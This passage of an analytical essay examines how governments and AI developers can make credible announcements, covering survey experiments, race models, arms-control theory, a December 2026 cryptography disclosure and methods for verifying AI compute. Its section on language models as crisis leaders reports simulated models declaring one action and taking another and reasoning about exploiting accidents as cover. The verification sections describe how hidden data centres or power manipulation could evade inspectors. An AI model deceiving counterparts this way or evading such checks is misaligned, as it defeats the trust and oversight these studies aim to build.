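Experimenters, unlike historians, can randomly choose who receives an announcement. But they have tested threats far more often than reassurance, and their subjects are mostly ordinary Americans or students.

### Paying to be believed

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person then learned that X's threat carried one kind of cost, at one of three prices on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

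| Kind of cost | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable than a costless one for every type of cost except installment costs, where the increase could be due to chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. People knew how much X could have paid, so they may have read a small payment as a sign of weak resolve. A government that adds only a token gesture to its notice may be no more believable than one that adds nothing.

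Quek suspects that reducible costs worked so well because X could recover its money by doing what it had said it would. Escrow works the same way, which is mildly encouraging for proposals to use it for AI. But X recovered its money by going to war, and people may judge a promise of peace differently.

The ratings at price 0 are a reason for caution. All four groups read about the same bare threat, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people at random, so the wording probably caused most of this 1.34-point gap, which is larger than the effect of the highest price in three of the four experiments.

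In earlier games for real money, Quek found that senders with high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as theory predicts. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid. About half backed down after a free threat (51% online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT). Senders apparently had more faith in costly signals than receivers did.

### Promises and broken promises

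In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) studied the promise, made with many threats, to leave the target alone if it gives way. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, promising peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatening to harass American forces if it refused. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The experimenters also varied which country was militarily stronger in the region.

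A Chinese record of restraint raised belief in China's promise by 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. It did not make China's threat less believable. Chinese military superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points but lowered belief in the promise by 0.18. This is a problem for a country that leads in AI, because its lead makes rivals fear it more but trust its reassurances less. The effects were modest, though, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people believed its promise.

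In the scenario where China broke its word to Vietnam, it also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the effect of the broken commitment from that of the aggression. He asked 1,515 American adults about a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some read that China was building up, and others that Japan was. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

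Learning of the broken commitment reduced belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would believe such promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were 0.16 points and 5 percentage points, and chance could explain the second. A government that breaks a pledge therefore seems to lose more credibility with a rival's public than with an ally's.

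Breaking the commitment carried a penalty, but perhaps not a heavy one, since it did not clearly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government. Takei also leaves open whether the prospect of this penalty makes the original promise more believable, which a theory of tied hands requires.

The evidence on domestic punishment is mixed. Two survey experiments found that Americans disapprove of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, but Takei and a colleague failed to reproduce one of these results in 2023. Some evidence suggests that foreigners notice audience costs when a leader makes a threat. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports that 1,404 Americans, placed on the threatened side, expected the foreign leader to suffer at home for backing down. They expected this equally of dictators and elected leaders. In an earlier study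 by Takei of 1,203 Americans, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), public threats were only slightly more convincing than private ones.

### Suspicious readers

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly concessions increased trust mainly among people who had needed the least reassurance, so these signals pushed opinions further apart.

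Suppose one adviser puts the chance that a rival is aggressive at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7. The rival then sends a notice of a kind that peaceful states are three times as likely to send as aggressive ones. If both advisers accept that ratio, their estimates fall to about 0.13 and 0.44, and the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.31. If the second adviser suspects a trick and decides that an aggressor would be just as likely to send the notice, his estimate stays at 0.7 and the gap widens to nearly 0.58.

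People may also be quicker to believe hostile signals than conciliatory ones. Kim (2021), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that Americans saw even small military mobilisations as hostile but doubted that even large withdrawals were conciliatory. If officials react the same way, one alarming move at a data centre could undo the effect of several reassuring ones.

### Reassurance with money at stake

Unlike survey respondents, participants in Yoder and Haynes's experiment had money at stake. The experiment paid 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, to play Kydd's two-meeting game. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The best outcome in the second meeting paid a dollar, and the first meeting was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

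A cooperative first move was a better sign of trustworthiness when the first meeting mattered more. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of these moves when the meeting mattered least and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Cooperating when more was at stake also raised partners' trust more.

Even so, most of the trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate at the second meeting. Their success rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first meeting was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. The rate reached at most 54% when initial trust was high. Between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict when trust was low, even at moderate stakes.

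Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence warranted. In situations where a trustworthy player should have cooperated at the first meeting, 43% of choices were refusals. In one such situation, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and refusing $0.65. Players who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated. They also gained less trust from seeing a friendly move. A well-designed gesture can evidently fail because of who receives it. Players could not send each other messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped.

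### When a peaceful move comes out hostile

Other experimenters have deliberately introduced errors into players' moves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. In some versions, each intended move had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

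At that error rate, two players who always mean to cooperate have only about a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an error. Errors also make a hostile move weaker evidence of hostile intent. If 80 of every 100 moves are meant to be cooperative, 10 of those will come out hostile by mistake, along with about 17.5 of the 20 that are meant to be hostile. So 10 of every 27.5 hostile moves, or 36%, are accidents.

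When players could gain from cooperating, the successful ones were lenient. They did not retaliate for the first hostile move, and many tried to restore cooperation after punishing a partner. A government can be this patient only if it can survive the first attack, as Jervis argued about surprise in general.

In a sequel, *"I'm just a soul whose intentions are good"* (2017), Arechar and colleagues let players say which move they had intended. This is the nearest laboratory equivalent of calling a rival to report that an AI agent has escaped from a test. Lying carried no direct penalty, yet most players told the truth. Communication increased cooperation when the rewards for cooperating were high, but reduced it overall when they were low. An incident channel may therefore work best between governments that already have strong reasons to avoid a clash, and could disappoint those that hope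 it will create such reasons.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Governments are exploring the use of AI to analyse intelligence and plan for crises, so it matters how language models treat announcements. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested showed some tendency to escalate, often unpredictably.

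Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded what models announced separately from what they did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, declared an intention and privately chose an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. Because the two sides went through these steps independently, a declaration seems to have served less as a warning for that turn than as a record the rival could use to judge later declarations.

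Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Gemini managed only 50%. Claude's honesty depended on the stakes:

| Severity of Claude's action | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Opponents could see this pattern in their record of past turns but did not adapt to it. They rated Claude's recent announcements highly credible 51% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Gemini. If human analysts make the same mistake, a developer could build trust with years of accurate notices about minor training runs, then exploit that trust when announcing an important one.

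In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate moves and then made them. Its opponents treated these announcements as credible, escalated, and beat it in all four of its games against other models. This result fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, since these rivals were trying to gain territory and GPT-5.2's reassurance signaled that they could take it safely.

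When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight. In one of them, it showed restraint for most of the game, and in the next-to-last turn it announced a move at level 350 but made one at level 80. In the last turn it announced level 725, an expanded nuclear campaign. In his main account, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose that level and a random accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war, but in a footnote he writes that the model chose all-out war itself. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2's moves did not match its announcements, and it predicted a conventional offensive. When a player often announces more than it does, its rival can be unprepared for an announcement that turns out to be true.

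In 86% of Payne's games, a random accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was unintended. Claude and GPT-5.2 both reasoned about exploiting the confusion, Claude by using its accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats. Most of the human players in Arechar's experiment, by contrast, were honest about their intentions. Both players in a game could benefit from cooperating, whereas Payne's models were fighting over territory that only one side could hold.

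Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. The models' options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them.

Some of Payne's broader conclusions rest on very little evidence. He argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, citing the only game between two copies of Claude, who used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their only game lasted 40 turns.

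The instructions also shaped the models' behaviour. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often praised its own unpredictability as a strategy. Claude wrote something similar when it played that leader. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

A few traits do seem to persist across versions. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which older models made nearly 32,000 decisions, Payne and a colleague found that OpenAI's models were too cooperative and Google's were ruthless. All three models in the nuclear games now have successors, so a government that uses a model to interpret a rival's notices would need to test the version it uses, with the instructions its officials would give it.

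### From players to governments

Leaders may differ from the public less than one might expect. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave a survey experiment on costly threats to current and former members of Israel's parliament, who responded much like ordinary citizens. Yoder and Haynes, however, think policymakers might reason more carefully than students, in which case reassurance would work more often than it did in their laboratory. Governments also have intelligence agencies and time to debate, while most experimental subjects decide alone within minutes.

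The difference in stakes is a harder problem. A student who cheats gains a few cents, far less than a state could gain from a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest describe the trouble that rising powers have in reassuring others, and also a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change because new people take office or because overwhelming power tempts those already there. Players in Yoder and Haynes's game kept the same type through both meetings, so the game cannot show how people judge a promise from someone whose aims may change.

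Wargames about AI come closer to a real standoff. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies developing advanced AI. The facilitators recall that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The sessions were learning exercises, and the facilitators did not randomly choose which teams got advance notice of a rival's moves. Their observations therefore suggest what to test but can't show how much difference notice would make.

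## When does disclosure raise the danger?

Most of the experiments dealt with what a player intended to do. Disclosure also reveals what a player is able to do. Even a rival that fully believes the disclosure may cut corners to catch up, bargain harder, use the information to choose targets, or attack while it still can.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster harms everyone.

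A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capability can be anything from 0 to 2. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.3. How careful they are depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety, because a slightly better chance of winning doesn't outweigh the extra risk.
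- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- If each team knows both capabilities, the stronger one sets its safety at 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it were any more careful, the weaker team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

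The stronger team cuts its precautions because it knows how close the other is. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the same knowledge would make the stronger team completely safe, since its lead would be too large for anyone to close by taking risks. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
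|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capability varies more, as in the second row, skipping precautions has less effect on the result, and secrecy is much safer than openness. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Under openness, the winner takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. In the third row, with less enmity and less variation in capability, openness is safer than secrecy.

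Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information", but they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If openness halved the enmity in the first row, the chance of disaster would be 23%, compared with 33% under secrecy with full enmity. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it can't show whether openness would reduce it.

### When a small lead settles the race

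In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number they call decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

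In a model of competition between states, information about capabilities has two opposite effects: states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, disclosing both states' capabilities was safer than each state knowing only its own when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. The danger was never greater when neither state knew even its own capability than when each knew only its own, but governments can hardly choose that option because they already know what their own laboratories can do.

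Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases support the theory unevenly. The Soviet Union openly showed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. The researchers use the intercontinental missile race of the same period as Sputnik to show how secrecy can do harm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 Washington learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. The researchers suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But by their own figures the American force grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the growth came after the Americans knew they were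 ahead.

For AI, the theory supports openness about capabilities early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy near the end. This advice is hard to follow because rivals want information most when the end seems near, and they may disagree about how near it is. A government convinced that the next training run will decide the race could treat a close rival's published test scores as a reason to skip its own safety tests, even if the rival thinks the race has years to go. Both models concern knowledge of capability, so neither gives a developer a reason to hide an accident or a safety technique.

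### What inspectors also see

Disclosure can also help an enemy choose what to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. A state can prove that it is keeping to a limit by letting in the other side's inspectors, but inspectors who count its missiles may also learn how to destroy them.

A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little of military use that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow, no deal is possible.

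Suppose a state could arm secretly at a cost of 1, with a 20% chance of success. Success would leave it 30 better off than being caught and punished, so cheating has an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. Keeping the deal is worth 10, which the state loses if the other side finds out. Successful arming always becomes known, and inspectors catch some share d of the other 80% of attempts. Ignoring the difference between present and future gains, the state will comply if:

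10 × (0.2 + 0.8d) ≥ 5

Inspectors need at least a 38% chance of detecting cheating if successful cheating is worth 30, and at least a 75% chance if it is worth 45. Suppose that access good enough for more than a 60% chance would show the inspecting side how to win a war. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second, which requires more access than the inspected side could safely allow.

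Iraq is their leading example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. The case is ambiguous because Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and may have obstructed inspections for that reason too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections.

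AI projects contain several kinds of secret, and the trade-off is worse for some than for others:

- **Data-centre locations.** A rival's satellites can probably find a very large site, so publishing its address may reveal little. An inspector inside could learn which hall holds the best chips and which power lines and cooling pumps keep it running, which is what a saboteur would want to know.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A Cold War inspector who saw a missile could not take it home, but one with full access to the weights could leave with the weapon.
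- **Training methods.** An inspector may be able to remember a valuable method without copying anything. A developer can also change its methods quickly, and military and commercial methods may be the same, so checking them would require frequent and intrusive visits.

Coe and Vaynman expected inspections to be less risky at civilian sites in a country with a free press, because few other secrets would be nearby. But a leading AI company's data centre may be civilian and still hold its owner's most valuable secrets. Civilian use is also an obstacle to a deal, because states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian technology (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

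In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether the other side is arming, however tempting it is to cheat. Technical methods of checking a claim without exposing anything else could therefore do more than greater goodwill to make agreement easier. Some limits may not need inspectors, because what they restrict is visible from outside, such as the number of battleships in a harbour or the size of a new power station beside a data centre.

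### Disclosing only on conditions

A state that badly wants to prove something may still stay silent because the proof would help its rival exploit it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton analyse players who can reveal private information on condition that the other player has bound itself not to misuse it. In one of their examples, two countries dispute territory. One doesn't know how strong the other's army is, and inspectors sent to find out would also discover that army's weak point.

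Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 from fighting, whoever wins. The challenger thinks the defender is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30% chance. Fighting is therefore worth 60 to a strong defender and 20 to a weak one. If the challenger offers 60, it avoids war for certain and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak defender accepts and the challenger keeps 80, but a strong defender fights and the challenger can expect only 20, for an average of 50. The challenger therefore offers 20, which leads to war half the time.

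Suppose a strong defender wants to prove its strength through inspections and secure a settlement that gives it 65 and the challenger 35. The challenger would prefer this to war, which would give it only 20. But if the inspections also revealed a weak point that let the challenger win 70% of the time, war would give it 60 and it would attack. The defender therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens anyway.

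Conditional disclosure solves this. The defender commits to admitting inspectors if and only if the challenger is already bound to offer 65 and leave the weak point alone. The challenger gains by accepting, because its average rises from 50 to 57.5. Neither side has to trust the other's character, but the arrangement needs evidence the defender can't fake, a commitment the challenger can't escape, and a way for the defender to examine that commitment before revealing anything.

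Computer programs could in principle meet the last two requirements by reading each other's code. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each program simulates the other to see how it would respond. Each also has a small chance of acting without simulating, so that they don't simulate each other forever. Governments have no equivalent method. The challenger in the example gains 25 by breaking its promise once the inspectors have reported, and it cannot unlearn where the weak point is.

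*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical even for software agents. For AI developers, it could bring back the original problem, because the code may be one of the secrets they want to protect. Having a third party enforce the commitment seems more realistic, though both sides would have to trust that party.

Being able to disclose can itself be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a listener who learned everything about the speaker would leave the speaker with only the minimum the speaker would accept. In some equilibria, a speaker who can prove the truth ends up worse off than one who can't. If an AI developer builds an excellent system for documenting its capabilities, rivals and regulators may then expect to see the documents.

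### A truth that frightens

A disclosure can cause alarm without revealing any weakness. Suppose a government believes that its rival's lead in AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and will attack if it expects the lead to exceed 8 months. If the rival says nothing, the government expects a lead of 6 months, the average, and waits. If the rival proves that its lead is 10 months, the government attacks.

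The race models leave this danger out because the weaker side can't attack. In these models, a government that discovers it is hopelessly behind just becomes more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. They also cite Bas and Coe's model of states trying to acquire new weapons, in which a rival's estimate of how soon a programme will finish predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. On this view, disclosing a completion date to a hostile government is particularly dangerous.

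Silence doesn't reliably protect a leader either, because it looks worse once others disclose. If every state with a lead of less than 6 months proved it, the government's estimate of the silent states' leads would rise from 6 months to 9, and it would attack.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide how much to reveal after their models found flaws in the mathematics behind some widely used codes. Some earlier disclosures had been fuller. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

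In November Anthropic prepared papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government before publication, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Rumours spread before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. On 26 November *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used code that the papers did not threaten, as Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recounts. After publication, outside experts could check the attack and explain that it was impractical because it required a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

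The next disclosure was much less complete. On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use. They did not name the cryptography, and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models.

| Question | What the companies did |
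|---|---|
| Whom did they tell first? | The US government, which they also consulted closely on what to disclose and when |
| What did they tell the public? | The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat, do not affect the new US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers |
| What did they withhold? | Which codes are affected, how the attacks work and exactly when they found them |
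| What did they promise to do? | Move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years early, and make it harder for their models to help develop new attacks |

The public part gave defenders a reason to act and instructions for doing so. The companies also backed their advice by spending money and effort to speed up their own move. But outsiders could not check the claim that there was no immediate threat, whereas they had been able to check the lattice papers. The two announcements were also easy to confuse. Eurasia Review cautions against treating the government's later warning as proof of the earlier rumour, or the reassurance about the lattice papers as a guarantee about other discoveries. It argues that secrecy makes clear, dated statements more necessary.

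A foreign government could conclude from the joint statement that American companies had acted responsibly, since the post-quantum standards are public and any country can adopt them. Or it could notice that the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as protecting them, learned the details first. Other researchers can also learn from the statement that there is something to find, that two groups found it independently, and that they need not look in the post-quantum standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that merely showing something is possible can increase competition. Rivals may not have drawn any of these conclusions.

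AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP, and the companies appeared to confirm that they were still running tests. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support of their position. She had published an article on the question the day before.

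Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. She supports the first and opposes the second. Companies should work with governments and cryptographers when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and repair them. But codes earn trust by surviving open, hostile scrutiny, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would leave others free to find the same flaws. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

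Her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If others will eventually find the same weaknesses, withholding the details only delays their exposure, which helps if people replace the affected codes in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for revealing the rest. Without one, a suspicious government has little basis for judging whether the delay protects users or preserves a weapon.

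## How can declarations about AI be checked?

Some declarations about AI concern physical things such as chips, which somebody made, sold and installed. Others concern what a model can do or what its owner uses it for, which no satellite can photograph. Each kind can be false in its own way:

| What a state or developer declares | What a false declaration might look like |
|---|---|
| Chips owned | A register that omits smuggled chips or lists working ones as scrap |
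| Data centres | A full list of commercial sites that leaves out one in a disused mine |
| Training runs above a threshold | One large run reported as several small ones |
| Evaluation results | Genuine scores from a weaker version of the model |
| Internal use of a model | "Office work", when thousands of copies are designing the next model |
| Military uses | An army's paperwork assistant, but not the system that picks its targets |

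In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use. Checking a declaration of use may require a company to submit its model weights and algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of helping an enemy choose targets.

### Known systems and hidden ones

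Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing happened as described and was within the rules, and they must rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

Ruling out undeclared computing is harder than checking a declared training run, because a declaration lets inspectors know where to go, what they should find there and whom to question. To show that no secret run exists, they would have to search a whole country, and even if they found nothing, they might have looked in the wrong places.

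A government that wants to cheat will chothe method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a falsified training record 90% of the time, secret work in a declared data centre 70% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. The government would build the hidden data centre, and inspectors would have only a 30% chance of catching it, even if they improved their checks on training records.

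### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to its data centre.

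Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, but that would still leave around a million, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal the location either, and the sites Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.)

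### Satellites and electricity

A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment it needs looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

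Electricity records are also poor at revealing small sites. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to examine one by one. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

Even large sites may go undetected if a country deliberately hides them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need extensive hands-on maintenance. Hiding them in mines would be easier, and in ordinary industrial buildings easier still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis,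 and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

### Inspectors on site

An inspector inside a building can see at once whether it is a data centre, and can count the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for similar work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses what each of the agency's methods could offer AI. But a chip, unlike sealed uranium, can switch from permitted to forbidden work without anyone touching it.

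Power meters give inspectors only limited information about what the chips are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector with a perfect meter and an operator who controls everything else, including the chips' speed and the precision of their arithmetic. The operator could do the declared work with less electricity than the inspector assumes and use the rest for secret work. The inspector also cannot confirm from the meter that the declared work took place at all.

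As a cruder check, inspectors could install slow cables between chips and seal them. The owner could then keep serving customers but would struggle to train a new model, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

### Repeating part of the work

To check a particular training run, inspectors can repeat samples of it. A typical scheme has four steps:

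1. The operator saves the model at intervals, along with the code and data for each stretch of training.
2. For each stretch, it gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the saved material. The string reveals nothing about the material but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
3. The inspectors choose some stretches at random.
4. The operator sends the material for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both sides have secured. Computers there repeat the calculation and report only whether the results match.

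Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to 26%. AI chips don't always produce the same result twice, so inspectors also have to distinguish small natural differences from falsification.

Inspectors who sample an operator's records cannot find work that the operator never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the traffic leaving a cluster. Inspectors pick fingerprints, and the operator must show which declared work produced them. If the confirmed work would have taken all of the cluster's time, none was left for a secret project. Cryptographers are also developing mathematical proofs that a calculation ran as stated, so that nobody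 would have to repeat the calculation to check it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys such proofs for training and running models, and looks for hardware that could reduce their considerable computing overhead.

### Secure hardware

Some checks could run on the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing that data to each other. A rival could then test a model and learn only whether it passed. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

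*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design for ARIA, a British government research agency. An extra processor would monitor each AI chip and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. An enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building this mechanism into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

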